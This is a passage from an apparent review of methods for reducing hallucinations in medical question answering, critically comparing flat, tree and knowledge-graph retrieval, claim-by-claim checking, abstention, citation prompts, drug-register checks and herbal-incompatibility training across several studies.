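Masimov and colleagues describe this as a roughly tenfold reduction, but they compare 284 false claims with 32 answers. The number of false claims fell from 284 to 49, or by a factor of about six.

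The 1.7% also leaves out errors that the verifier accepted. To estimate how many there were, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found five errors. The researchers adjusted for how they had chosen the sample and estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. That would be about 450 of the 14,274 accepted claims, or roughly one for every four answers. Even the low end of the interval implies 95 missed errors, nearly twice the 49 that the 1.7% is based on.

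The missed errors were also small. Two answers gave a threshold of 175 beats per minute for episodes of fast heart rhythm, instead of the guideline's 170. Another described a treatment as recommended, although the guideline only advises doctors to consider it. The researchers suggest a separate check that compares numbers and recommendation wording with the retrieved text, and estimate that it would have caught four of the five.

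A second model could also help decide which claims a person should review. GPT-5.4 disputed 11 of the 100 accepted claims in the sample. Three of those 11 were wrong, compared with two of the other 89. These numbers are small, and one internist made all the judgments. But checking was cheap. The main experiment cost $35.42, less than two cents per final answer.

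## Do trees and knowledge graphs work better than flat retrieval?

Trees and knowledge graphs usually beat flat retrieval in direct comparisons, by a fraction of a percentage point to about 20 points. Much of the gain seems to come from splitting the sources in better places, adding material or training the model, and less from following links between facts. In one study, models using either kind of search recommended herbal formulas that do not exist.

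### One question, three searches

Suppose a practitioner asks, "Which herbs should a patient with diarrhoea every day at dawn take?" The answer lies in three books. A diagnosis textbook states that this symptom points to a syndrome called kidney yang deficiency. A treatment manual recommends formula A for that syndrome, and a recipe book lists formula A's four herbs. (The books and formulas are made up.)

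A flat search should find the textbook passage about diarrhoea at dawn. It should also find other passages about diarrhoea, such as the recipe for formula B, which treats diarrhoea caused by bad food. Formula A's recipe mentions neither diarrhoea nor dawn, so it may not be among the top k results. The model might then guess formula A's herbs or give formula B's instead.

A tree keeps every passage under its book, chapter and section. The system can choose the most relevant book first, then a chapter, and search only there. In the treatment manual, formula A appears under "Diarrhoea: kidney yang deficiency" and formula B under "Diarrhoea: bad food", so the headings separate two formulas with similar descriptions. But because a tree follows the layout of the books and formula A's recipe is in a different book, the system needs a second search to find it.

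Researchers call each fact in a knowledge graph a triple, because it consists of two items and the relation between them. The items are the graph's nodes, or entities. The system finds the node for the symptom and follows the links:

diarrhoea at dawn → kidney yang deficiency → formula A → four herbs

The recipe no longer has to resemble the question, because the system reaches it through the links. Formula B's herbs belong to a different node, which should make it harder to mix up the two recipes. However, the graph holds only what its builders extracted. If they left out the doses or the patients who should not take formula A, the model won't receive that information.

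Real systems often don't fit into just one of these categories. Some use headings or triples only to split and index the text, then rank everything by similarity, as a flat search would.

### What OpenTCM's 99% measures

He, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *OpenTCM*, used language models to turn 68 classical books on gynaecology and childbirth into a graph with 48,406 entities and 152,754 relations. They describe following a path through the graph from symptom to syndrome to treatment to ingredient, and argue that flat retrieval typically misses these connections.

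The graph may not fully support that path. The paper lists ten types of relation, including "treat disease", "symptoms present" and "ingredient use", but none that names a syndrome. The models may have stored syndromes as diseases. Four of the ten only record which book, chapter, section or category something belongs to. The counts for the ten types add up to about 204,500, well above the stated total.

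Four experts rated the system's answers, and the table shows the share that counted as correct.

| System | 257 ingredient questions | 303 diagnostic questions |
|---|---|---|
| KIMI | 53.9% | 50.2% |
| BianCang | 47.1% | 44.7% |
| OpenTCM | 99.0% | 98.8% |

The two baselines were KIMI, a general Chinese model, and BianCang, the specialised model that repeated one lung diagnosis for unrelated patients. Neither was a flat search of the same 68 books, which might have scored just as well, so the results do not test whether graph retrieval finds what flat retrieval misses.

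The standard for a correct answer was also fairly low. He and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the experts scored its relevance at 3 or more on a scale of 1 to 5. An answer with a wrong herb could pass if the expert found the rest acceptable. OpenTCM's average scores were 4.38 and 4.05, so most of its answers probably scored well above 3.

Agreement between the experts, corrected for chance, was close to zero, at 0.057 for the ingredient questions and −0.013 for the diagnostic ones. This is less damaging than it sounds, because if two experts independently rate 99% of answers as correct, they will agree about 98% of the time by chance, leaving almost no room for agreement beyond chance.

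The figure for KIMI is more of a problem, because the experts' agreement on its diagnostic answers was −0.331. If He and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement among several raters, the lowest possible value with four raters is −0.333, which would require a two–two split on every question. KIMI's accuracy of about 50% would then depend almost entirely on which experts scored its answers.

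The experts also checked 1,795 of the graph's triples. The best-performing prompt had a precision of 98.55% and a recall of 99.60%, from which F1 should be

2 × 98.55 × 99.60 / (98.55 + 99.60) = 99.07%

The paper reports 99.55%. This looks like a slip, because the accuracy figure calculated from the same counts is consistent with the precision and recall.

### Flat and graph retrieval with the same model

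Zhang and colleagues compared plain RAG with GraphRAG, a comparison that OpenTCM lacks. Their ZhiFangDanTai system recommends formulas from a description of symptoms. Before adding their own training, they tested both methods with the same language model and k set to 3.

GraphRAG groups related nodes into communities and has a language model combine partial answers from each, rather than following a path as in the diarrhoea example. Zhang and colleagues used seven communities, covering diseases, formulas, ingredients, suitable patients, tongue and pulse signs, contraindications and preparation. The model that writes the final answer therefore receives a summary generated by another model call, whereas in plain RAG it receives the passages themselves.

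They used two measures of hallucination. The "counter coarse hallucination rate" is the likelihood that a whole answer is factually accurate, so despite its name, a higher score is better. FactScore looks at individual facts:

FactScore = supported facts / all facts stated

The table subtracts both scores from 100%, so lower numbers are better. For the patient records, k was 2.

| Test | Error measured | No retrieval | Plain RAG | GraphRAG |
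|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula records, Llama | Inaccurate answers | 12.8% | 11.1% | 8.5% |
| | Unsupported facts | 7.6% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Formula records, Qwen | Inaccurate answers | 12.6% | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| | Unsupported facts | 7.4% | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Patient records, Llama | Inaccurate answers | 18.7% | 26.2% | 24.1% |
| | Unsupported facts | 23.0% | 18.6% | 16.4% |

GraphRAG beat plain RAG in every row, by about two to four percentage points. The consistency is encouraging, but each difference is small compared with the apparent noise. The paper reports Qwen's share of unsupported facts without retrieval twice, on what seems to be the same test, as 9.4% in one place and 7.4% in the other.

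On the patient records, which came from an online consultation site, answers were inaccurate more often with either kind of retrieval than without retrieval, although a larger share of the individual facts had support. Patients describe their problems in everyday language, and the graph came from formula databases, so the search may often have found a formula for a similar complaint with a different cause.

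Training the model to use retrieved text, through supervised learning on example answers, nearly removed the graph's advantage. After training, the rate of inaccurate answers was 8.9% with plain RAG and 8.7% with GraphRAG, and the gap in unsupported facts had shrunk to 0.7 points. Organising passages into a graph may help less once a model has learned to use flat passages well.

Zhang and colleagues report that plain RAG and GraphRAG both sometimes produced prescriptions that don't exist. For a patient with palpitations and a tired back, GraphRAG suggested "Jin Yin Hua Qing Re Tang" (honeysuckle heat-clearing decoction), which the researchers marked as a hallucination. The name follows the usual pattern of a main herb, an effect and the word for decoction.

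Their second example shows how hard it is to judge these errors. GraphRAG recommended Zhi Shi Wan, a pill based on bitter orange, and listed eight ingredients. The researchers marked the recipe as wrong because it included rhinoceros horn, ophiopogon and sophora root. Their own finished model listed the same eight ingredients, and they praised its "correct herb combinations", so at least one verdict must be wrong. Plain RAG listed only three ingredients but gave the same unusual dosing schedule as GraphRAG, starting at 20 pills and rising to 30. The two searches may have found the same record, in which case GraphRAG could have correctly copied an authentic variant.

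### Does the tree help, or the way it cuts the books?

The largest reported gain comes from *Improving TCM question answering through tree-organized self-reflective retrieval with LLMs* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026; first version posted in 2025). Liu and colleagues arranged 33 university textbooks on Chinese medicine as a tree of chapters, titles and points of knowledge, with triples and the original text attached to each point. They kept the text because an idea in Chinese medicine often takes a long sentence to express, and a triple alone loses part of it.

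GPT-4 answered 600 questions from China's licensing exam for practitioners of traditional medicine.

| Version | 420 factual questions | 180 case questions | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 226 | 109 | 335 (55.8%) |
| Plain RAG | 204 | 95 | 299 (49.8%) |
| Tree RAG | 289 | 132 | 421 (70.2%) |
| Tree RAG with self-reflection | 324 | 130 | 454 (75.7%) |

GPT-4 answered 86 more questions correctly with tree RAG than with no retrieval, a gain of about 14 percentage points. The gain over plain RAG was larger, at 122 questions, because plain RAG had lowered GPT-4's score by 36 questions.

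With self-reflection, the system discards irrelevant material, breaks the question into parts if nothing useful remains, and checks whether the retrieved text supports its answer. This improved answers only to the factual questions. The paper reports 67.3% accuracy for the specialised model HuatuoGPT-II, but 378 correct answers out of 600 is 63%.

The two RAG versions differed in more than the tree. Tree RAG took five of its 15 entries from a keyword search of the triples, which can match the exact name of a formula that an embedding might confuse with another. It also used a third fewer tokens per question than plain RAG, so GPT-4 probably received less irrelevant text. A flat system with a keyword search and shorter passages might have closed some of the gap.

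Checks of the retrieved text gave conflicting results. Ten experts examined the top 15 entries for each of ten questions from a university course and judged 38% of the entries useful with the tree and 27% without it. In an automatic evaluation on the licensing exam, the retrieved text scored 0.721 for precision both with and without the tree, and its recall score fell from 0.877 to 0.829 with the tree.

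Liu and colleagues interpret the lower recall as a sign that the system filtered out noise. Filtering out noise would normally also raise precision, which did rise to 0.868 in the version with self-reflection. For the tree alone, the automatic scores do not explain why GPT-4 answered 122 more questions correctly.

In one example, a question about the four-ingredient Qianjin Weijing decoction, GPT-4 alone chose the wrong answer and listed peony root, platycodon, ephedra and lepidium seed as ingredients, though the formula contains none of them. The full tree system answered correctly. This shows the benefit of having the textbooks, but a flat search that found the recipe could have helped too.

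In *TCM-DiffRAG*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of structure. They split the same 580 books on Chinese medicine in different ways and had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer exam questions, with k set to 20. The passages averaged about 330 tokens whether they split the books at a fixed length or by heading.

| Search method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 40.3% |
| Passages of fixed length | 54.0% |
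| Passages cut at headings | 64.0% |
| Passages found through triples | 62.7% |
| Headings and triples together | 68.7% |

Splitting the text at headings instead of at fixed lengths raised accuracy by ten points. Li and colleagues call this version a "macro knowledge graph" and liken it to a tree diagram, but it ranks all 433,950 passages by cosine similarity, as a flat search would, rather than moving from book to chapter to section. The improvement therefore comes from passages that start and end in sensible places and usually carry their own titles. They note that fixed-length splitting often cut through tables whose contents the exam covered.

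The version with triples did not follow links either. It compared the question with each triple and fetched the passages that the best matches came from. It scored 1.3 points lower than the version with headings, a difference of only eight questions even if the researchers used their whole set of 600.

Combining the two methods gave the best result, but the combined version kept every passage that either method found, so it could give the model far more text than either method alone. The study did not test a heading-based search that retrieved as many passages.

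The complete TCM-DiffRAG system adds a second graph. To build it, Li and colleagues had a language model write out the reasoning behind each of tens of thousands of solved cases, then converted that reasoning into a graph. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to break a new question into triples, which the system matches to the graph. The table shows how the complete system changed the accuracy of qwen-plus, a stronger model than GPT-3.5.

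| Test | qwen-plus alone | With TCM-DiffRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 92.7% | 95.2% |
| Syndromes in hospital records | 36.1% | 78.8% |
| Syndromes as diagnosed by one school of practitioners | 3.8% | 35.6% |

The graph is only one of several possible causes of these gains. The small trained model scored 74% on the hospital records without retrieval, so training on similar cases accounts for much of the 78.8%. On the exam questions, ordinary RAG did not help qwen-plus or DeepSeek-R1, probably because their training already covered most of the material. The ten-point benefit from splitting text at headings may also be smaller for models like these.

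### Graph retrieval in general medicine

In general medicine, a standard graph added almost nothing to plain RAG, while a more specialised design added about five points. *Medical Graph RAG* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared four set-ups on 11 sets of multiple-choice and fact-checking questions. All the retrieval methods searched the same material. The averages below are calculated from the paper's GPT-4 results.

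| Method | MedQA | Average of 11 sets |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 78.2% | 81.1% |
| Plain RAG | 88.1% | 85.3% |
| GraphRAG | 88.9% | 85.6% |
| MedGraphRAG | 91.3% | 90.9% |

MedGraphRAG combines a graph with a tree. The graph has three layers: hospital records, medical papers and textbooks, and a dictionary of standard medical terms. It links terms in a patient's record to related entries in the literature, and links those entries to definitions in the dictionary. To form the tree, the system groups small graphs under tags such as "symptoms" and "medication", then merges similar groups into broader ones.

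To answer a question, the system starts with the broadest tags and picks the closest match at each level until it reaches one small graph. It writes an answer from that graph, then works back up the levels and revises the answer using the broader summaries.

Wu and colleagues started from GraphRAG and added the parts of their system one at a time to see which ones mattered. Cutting the text by topic and describing entities in more detail raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.5 points on three question sets. Linking the records to papers and definitions added another 0.7 to 3.3 points. The search through the tags, including the repeated revisions, added only 0.2 to 1.5 points. The links to good sources seem to have helped more than the tree.

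Smaller models gained more from MedGraphRAG. On MedQA, Llama 3 8B scored 64.3% with plain RAG, 64.8% with standard GraphRAG and 74.2% with MedGraphRAG. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the tests did not measure hallucinations.

In one of the paper's examples, a patient has heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease. GraphRAG suggested bronchodilators, which open the airways, without mentioning that some can worsen heart failure. MedGraphRAG recommended bisoprolol or metoprolol, which Wu and colleagues describe as safely managing both conditions. These drugs treat heart failure, and patients with COPD can usually take them, but they don't treat COPD or replace bronchodilators. The graph may have retrieved accurate evidence that the drugs are safe in COPD, which either the answer or the researchers' account of it misstated as evidence that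 they treat COPD.

### What structure cannot fix

Zhang and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that graph retrieval combined with training reduces hallucination. In simplified form, it is

chance of hallucination ≤ ε + δ

Here ε is the chance that the retrieved text lacks the relevant facts, and δ is the chance that the model departs from the text. If the search misses the facts 20% of the time and the model departs from the text 5% of the time, the limit is 25%.

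This formula applies equally to graphs and flat search, so a graph helps only if it makes ε or δ smaller, and showing that takes an experiment. The formula also assumes that the retrieved facts are true.

A graph cannot supply facts that its sources lack. In the TCM-DiffRAG study, four models scored between 3% and 7% on cases from one school of practitioners. Ordinary RAG over the 580 books, which contained few passages about that school's methods, brought no significant improvement. Scores rose to between 35% and 38% only after Li and colleagues added graphs based on the school's own solved cases and the model trained on them. OpenTCM has a similar limit because its books cover gynaecology, obstetrics and fertility. A question about a child's cough may have no suitable starting node, and following links from the nearest one would lead to linked facts that don't answer the question.

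Building a graph can also introduce errors that the sources did not contain, because a language model usually extracts the triples. OpenTCM's precision of 98.55% is excellent, but across 152,754 relations it implies about 2,200 false ones. For a formula with ten ingredients, if each link has an independent 98.55% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is

0.9855¹⁰ = 0.864

About one such formula in seven would then have at least one wrong ingredient. A flat system gives the model the original sentence, which it may read correctly, while a graph without the source text gives it only "formula A contains ginger", with no sign that the extraction went wrong.

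Model-written entries, such as the contraindications DeepSeek supplied for ZhiFangDanTai, can add further errors. *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (2026) points out that few systems keep a quality score for each triple and carry it through retrieval to the prompt. A system with such scores could rank facts with direct support in a source higher, or flag doubtful ones in the prompt.

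A system that searches a tree or graph has to start at the right node, and it often finds that node by similarity, which has the same weaknesses as in a flat search. Li and colleagues suggest that their triples did slightly worse than headings because the system compared whole questions with triples without first picking out the key terms. A tree adds more chances for error, since a wrong choice near the top can exclude the right passage. If a system chooses correctly 95% of the time at each of four levels, it reaches the right place only 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

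Similar names make retrieval harder. If a system confused the two halloysite decoctions in Zhang and colleagues' records, it would follow every link correctly and still return a complete, authentic recipe meant for a different patient.

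## Can a system check its answer, decline, or name only real products?

A system can do all three, and each prevents some errors that remain after retrieval. In one cancer study, checking every claim improved half of the answers to the hardest questions but missed about half of the false statements. Declining makes the remaining answers more reliable, but it also withholds some correct ones. Matching names to a drug register can catch an invented drug, but not a real one recommended at the wrong dose or for the wrong patient.

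### Checking each claim

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) tested claim-by-claim checking on cancer guidelines. The system used GPT-4o for every step. It wrote an answer from seven retrieved passages and split the answer into single facts, usually about seven. For each fact, it ran a new search and used seven more passages to judge whether the fact was true. It rewrote the false ones, checked them again for up to three rounds, and worked the corrections into the answer.

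The check worked better with the new searches than with the original passages. The first search looks for text that resembles the question, but a fact the model added from memory may need a different passage to verify it. The system also treated the question as a source, so it did not flag a patient's age as false just because no guideline mentions it.

Medical experts reviewed 215 answers. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

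| Question set | Questions | False facts caught | Flags that were right | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, also used to tune the system | 50 | 78% | 66% | 10 | 4 |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 60 | 47% | 100% | 6 | 0 |
| Real tumour board cases | 40 | 46% | 85% | 20 | 3 |
| Neurology | 65 | 52% | 86% | 5 | 2 |

A tumour board is a meeting at which specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. Answers to the tumour board cases improved the most, probably because no guideline passage answers these cases directly and the first drafts left more to fix. However, one person rated these answers, whereas four doctors rated the second set without knowing each other's verdicts.

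The hallucination detection rate of up to 80% reported in the abstract comes from a different model, MedGemma 27B, on the questions used for tuning. GPT-4o detected 50% of hallucinations on those questions, 38% on the second set and 25% on the tumour board cases. The researchers counted hallucinations separately from other inaccuracies. All of these percentages are based on very few hallucinations. In the second set, about 2% of the 404 facts were hallucinations, or roughly eight, so 38% means that about three were detected.

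The prompt can make the check stricter or more lenient. Adding four worked examples raised the share of false facts it caught from 44% to 78%, but lowered the share of its flags that were right from 95% to 61%. Vladika and colleagues chose the version that caught more, reasoning that the rewriting step could dismiss false alarms. It usually did, but on the tumour board cases it turned 17% of the wrongly flagged facts into errors. Harmful corrections also occurred in the cardiology study by Masimov and colleagues.

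For large models, a much simpler method called self-refine did about as well as claim checking. The model criticises its own answer and rewrites it, without splitting it into facts. On a benchmark that scores how well answers follow guidelines, claim checking raised GPT-4o's score from 25.4 to 26.5, and self-refine raised it to 28.3. The two methods were nearly tied for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claim checking was clearly better for the small Llama 3.2 3B, raising its score from 20.2 to 24.6, while self-refine raised it to 21.0. Answers get credit for including the right recommendations, so a longer, more complete answer can score higher without containing fewer false statements.

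Unlike self-refine, claim checking gives the reader a source for each fact. When GPT-4o chose the passage that best matched a fact, its first choice was right 75% of the time. The whole process uses about ten times as many tokens as writing the answer alone.

Vladika and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in which clinicians trusted recommendations much more when they saw each claim linked to a guideline. This added trust is a benefit only if the check is reliable, because a doctor who sees seven facts marked as verified may look less carefully for an error that the check missed.

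Other designs add a second source of evidence. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) tests both whether the retrieved text supports a claim and whether the claim agrees with a biomedical knowledge graph. The graph may help when the passages don't mention the claim, as long as the graph is correct.

### Did the answer come from the evidence?

A system may answer correctly without using the retrieved passages. Sivakumar and colleagues built RAG-X to distinguish these answers from those that used the passages. It checks whether the passages contained the right answer and whether the system's response appeared to follow them. The table shows the results for their best system on the 59 preventive-care questions. The last row is 100% minus the three published shares.

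| Answer in the passages? | Response follows the passages? | RAG-X's label | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Effective use | 29 (49.2%) |
| Yes | No | Information blindness | 5 (8.5%) |
| No | Yes | Lucky guess | 20 (33.9%) |
| No | No | Correct rejection | 5 (8.5%) |

The system answered 71% of the questions correctly, but its passages contained the right answer for only 58%. A developer who saw only the accuracy would overestimate how often a doctor could verify an answer using the passages.

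The label "lucky guess" is misleading, because not all of the guesses were correct. The first and third rows add up to 49 responses, but 71% accuracy means that only about 42 of the 59 were correct, so at least seven of the 49 were wrong. RAG-X assigned the labels according to whether another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, judged that the response followed the passages, regardless of whether it was correct. Some of the 20 may also have had real support, since the program looked for the expected answer by matching words and similar sentences and could have missed a paraphrase.

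RAG-X requires the right answer in advance, so it can't protect a doctor who asks a new question. It is useful for deciding what to repair. Here, the search failed on 25 questions and the model missed an available answer on five, so improving the search should come before improving the prompt.

### Why a relevant passage may not be enough

In the kidney example at the start, both retrieved passages were relevant, but neither gave the dose for severe kidney failure. A system that checks only for relevance would let the model answer.

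Joren and colleagues also count context as insufficient if it is inconclusive or contradictory. If one passage gives a dose of 5 mg and another gives 10 mg, and neither indicates which patients it applies to, the model has no basis for choosing between them. Adding a passage that explains the difference would make the context sufficient.

Before the system answers, a language model can check whether the retrieved text contains enough information to answer the question. On 115 difficult general-knowledge examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro classified sufficiency correctly 93% of the time when given one worked example. The check doesn't require the right answer, so it could run on a live question. But sufficient context can still be false. A retired guideline that clearly states an old dose would pass, and so would a paper about a made-up disease.

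Declining whenever the context is insufficient would also discard many correct answers, because leading models of 2024 were right in 35–62% of such cases. As a rough illustration, suppose the context is insufficient for 31 of 100 medical questions and the same rates apply. Declining all 31 would lose 11 to 19 correct answers and prevent at most 12 to 20 wrong ones.

Joren and colleagues therefore used a small separate model to decide whether to answer, based on both the sufficiency test and the main model's confidence in its answer. Among the answers given, the share that were correct rose by 2–10%, depending on the model and how often it declined. Training a model to decline was less successful. After training, Mistral 3 declined more often but also gave fewer correct answers.

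### Do medical models decline when they should?

Medical models often answer even when the question lacks essential facts. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to remove the details needed to answer questions from two sets of medical exams. They also made versions with an added option to abstain. The models worked without retrieval, so the test concerns missing facts about the patient, not missing retrieved passages.

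Giving the models the option to abstain increased their uncertainty much more than removing essential details did. This is worrying because missing details are the reason a model should abstain. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement.

The researchers measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of plausible ones. They used questions with known answers to choose a probability cut-off, so that the set of options above it should include the right answer at least 90% of the time. Suppose the cut-off is 0.30 and a model gives four drugs probabilities of 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05. Two drugs stay in the set, so a cautious system would decline to choose. If the probabilities were 0.85, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, only one would stay.

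The 90% is an average over questions like those used to set the cut-off. The method doesn't guarantee 90% for rare diseases or new drugs, where flagging uncertain answers matters most. It also needs a fixed list of options, which doctors' questions rarely include.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested a method closer to claim checking. The method splits a scientific question or claim into the conditions that must hold, checks each against the evidence, and answers only if the evidence is sufficient. On two sets of scientific and biomedical questions, when the system declined a moderate share of them, the method reduced errors among the answers it gave, but overall accuracy improved little. Deciding when to answer often mattered more than the choice of model.

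### Withholding the weakest sentences

A system can also withhold part of an answer. *From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on summaries of radiology reports and doctor-patient conversations. The models received the source document directly, with no search step.

The ClinTrace method uses attention weights, which are numbers a model computes as it writes. They show how strongly each new token draws on each earlier one. For every token in the summary, ClinTrace adds up the attention on each source sentence and keeps the highest total. It then averages these totals over each summary sentence to get a groundedness score. A low score means that the attention was spread thinly, with no clear source. The system holds back the lowest-scoring sentences for a clinician to review.

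For HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model, 61.7% of sentences were faithful to the source. The table, calculated from the published rates, shows what would happen to 100 sentences as the system withholds more of them.

| Sentences shown | Faithful share | Unfaithful sentences still shown | Faithful sentences withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.7% | 38 | 0 |
| 80 | 72.6% | 22 | 4 |
| 60 | 76.8% | 14 | 16 |
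| 40 | 80.4% | 8 | 30 |

Withholding the first 20 sentences is worthwhile because about 16 of them are unfaithful. About 12 of the next 20 are faithful. Even then, almost a quarter of the remaining sentences are unfaithful, so a clinician would still have to check them.

The method barely worked for Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model. Withholding sentences raised the faithful share of its output from 62.2% to no more than about 65%. Simply comparing embeddings of the summary and the source detected its errors better than the method did. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to medical training, but one model of each kind is too few to establish that.

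ClinTrace adds almost no computation because the model already computes the attention weights, but hospitals usually can't see those weights in a commercial model. High attention to a source also doesn't prove that the source supports the sentence, so a misattributed result could get a high score. The study used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge which sentences were faithful, manually checked 100 of them, and counted partly supported sentences as unfaithful.

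### Does requiring citations help?

Telling a model to cite a source for every claim is the cheapest safeguard, but models can ignore the instruction. Pawlik and Deniziak (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Medical AI Through Citation Enforced Prompting in RAG Systems*, tested it on 500 medical licensing questions with six models of 8 to 35 billion parameters. They compared four conditions:

- no retrieval
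- retrieved textbook passages with an ordinary instruction to use them
- the same passages with an instruction to cite a source for every claim
- the same passages with an instruction to reason like an expert, step by step

Both of the simpler retrieval prompts generally did better than no retrieval. The expert prompt lowered accuracy in every model and left 95–98% of sentences without support in the passages. Pawlik and Deniziak conclude that mandatory citation is the safest of the four. But under that prompt, 87–88% of sentences from Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 were unsupported, and some models cited sources that did not exist.

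Those rates are weak evidence of how many of the models' statements were false. The program compared sequences of letters in each sentence with the passages and called the sentence unsupported if the similarity was below 0.22. A sound inference or a paraphrase could fail this test, and a sentence with the wrong dose could pass it, since "give 500 mg twice a day" and "give 50 mg twice a day" have nearly the same letters. The study is still good evidence that models go beyond the wording of their passages even when told to cite them.

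Pawlik and Deniziak also suggest warning doctors about unusually long answers, because length and unsupported sentences were strongly correlated (r = 0.81). They calculated the correlation from averages for each model and prompt. The expert prompt asked for long reasoning that the textbooks would not contain, which could produce the correlation by itself, so it remains unclear whether a long answer is less reliable than a short one to the same prompt.

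### Matching names to a register

A register check looks up every drug name in an answer before the user sees it. Software picks out the names, standardises the spelling, and searches an official list such as RxNorm, the US catalogue of drug names. The list must include synonyms, because "acetaminophen" and "paracetamol" are the same drug. If a name has no match, the system withholds the answer or sends it to a pharmacist.

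Existing systems mostly match names at an earlier stage, to find the right record. *OA-RAG* (Yang, Chen and Gao, 2026) links names to medical dictionaries such as SNOMED CT, a standard list of clinical terms. Its software tries an exact match first. If a name matches several entries, the software returns all of them. If no entry matches, it returns the five closest names so that the model can revise its query.

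Suggesting similar drug names is useful when a question contains a misspelling but dangerous in a finished answer. If a model invented "morvagliptin" and the software replaced it with the nearest real gliptin, details the model wrote for a nonexistent drug would appear under a real drug's name. A check before release should therefore stop at any unmatched name and leave the correction to a person or a new search.

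A missing entry also doesn't prove that a drug is invented. Yang, Chen and Gao warn their model that a dictionary may be incomplete, so a statement it fails to confirm may still be true. A drug approved last week or sold only abroad may be missing from a national register, so the check sometimes blocks a real drug, most often a new one.

None of these studies tested a register as a filter on finished answers. Exact matching is simple and predictable, so it should work well if the register is complete and the software finds every name, but nobody has measured how many invented prescriptions it would stop.

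### Answering from drug databases

A system can go further and take its facts from official records. In *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built DrugClaw, which draws on 57 drug information sources, including official US labels and reports of side effects. It converts drug names to standard ones, writes short programs to query the sources, and links its answer to the records it used. One mode makes a single pass, while the other connects the evidence in a graph, checks whether it is sufficient, and can search again.

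DrugAudit is the team's test of 3,772 drug questions. The table shows each system's answer score, which includes half a point for a partly correct answer, and its refusal rate. All the systems used GPT-5-mini, and the middle three are research systems that can use biomedical tools.

| System | Answer score | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.268 | 74% |
| ToolUniverse | 0.146 | 88% |
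| Biomni | 0.356 | 49% |
| DeepEvidence | 0.461 | 37% |
| DrugClaw, single pass | 0.656 | 41% |
| DrugClaw, graph | 0.685 | 48% |

DrugClaw did much better than the others, but the test suited it. For each item, the researchers queried one of DrugClaw's own sources and had Claude Opus 4.7 write a question that the resulting record would answer. On drug questions from two public benchmarks, the graph version led the next-best system by two to three percentage points, which was within the margin of error. GPT-5-mini scored low on its own more because it often refused to answer than because it made up facts.

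For some DrugAudit questions, the correct answer is that the database has no data. Wang and colleagues report that 91% of the single-pass version's refusals and 97% of the graph version's matched such an answer, compared with 1–5% for the other systems. These figures exclude refusals for which the software could not read the judging model's verdict. Across all questions, the software could not read 30% of the verdicts on the single-pass version and 47% on the graph version.

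The other systems' results suggest that this exclusion matters a great deal. ToolUniverse answered 12% of the questions, and at most 5% of its refusals matched a "no data" answer. Even if every question it answered had no data, such questions would make up at most about 16% of the test (12% + 5% of 88%), ignoring its own unreadable verdicts. DrugClaw refused 41–48% of the questions, so it probably refused at least a quarter of all questions even though the database had relevant data. The 91–97% figure would then apply to fewer than half of its refusals.

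Wang and colleagues acknowledge that DrugClaw covers rare and newly approved drugs less well, because its sources may not yet include their records. When those sources are insufficient, the graph version can search the web. Without web search, its answer score fell from 0.685 to 0.663, but a slightly larger share of its citations came from primary sources. Searching the web for a made-up name is risky, as the bixonimania hoax showed.

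The test doesn't measure two of this field's main problems. Its questions are about real drugs from the databases, so it can't show how DrugClaw handles an invented one. A citation counts as faithful if it comes from the right database, so a record for the wrong drug could pass. The entity check that Caruzzo and colleagues proposed would be a useful addition.

A single pass of DrugClaw takes 14 seconds and costs 1.2 cents per question, and the graph version takes 46 seconds and costs 2.5 cents.

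### Rules for herbal prescriptions

Chinese herbal medicine has written lists of forbidden pairs, which software can enforce directly or use to train a model. In *Syndrome, Synergy, and Safety* (September 2026), Chen, Du and colleagues tried training a model this way. Their checker starts each prescription at 1 and subtracts 0.5 for a pair that breaks the Eighteen Incompatibilities, 0.3 for a pair on another traditional list, the Nineteen Antagonisms, and 0.1 for a highly toxic herb. A prescription that combines licorice with kansui root and also contains a highly toxic herb would score 1 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The checker includes alternative herb names, so it can detect forbidden pairs written with synonyms.

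The researchers used the checker to build about 37,000 pairs of prescriptions. In each pair, one prescription passed the check and the other was the same prescription with a forbidden herb added. They trained models to prefer the version that passed, then gave them 53 prompts designed to provoke violations. The table shows how often four of the models broke a rule immediately before and after this training.

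| Model | Before rule training | After rule training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 3.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 33.8% | 27.1% |
| Mistral-24B | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 13.2% | 18.9% |

Violations fell in nine of the ten models tested and rose in Gemma-2-9B. With only 53 prompts, some of the changes amount to a single prescription. Llama had the best result, with about two violations instead of six. Chen and colleagues write that their models broke fewer rules than every untrained model they compared, but BenTsao, an existing Chinese medical model, had a rate of 19.8%, lower than both Mistral models.

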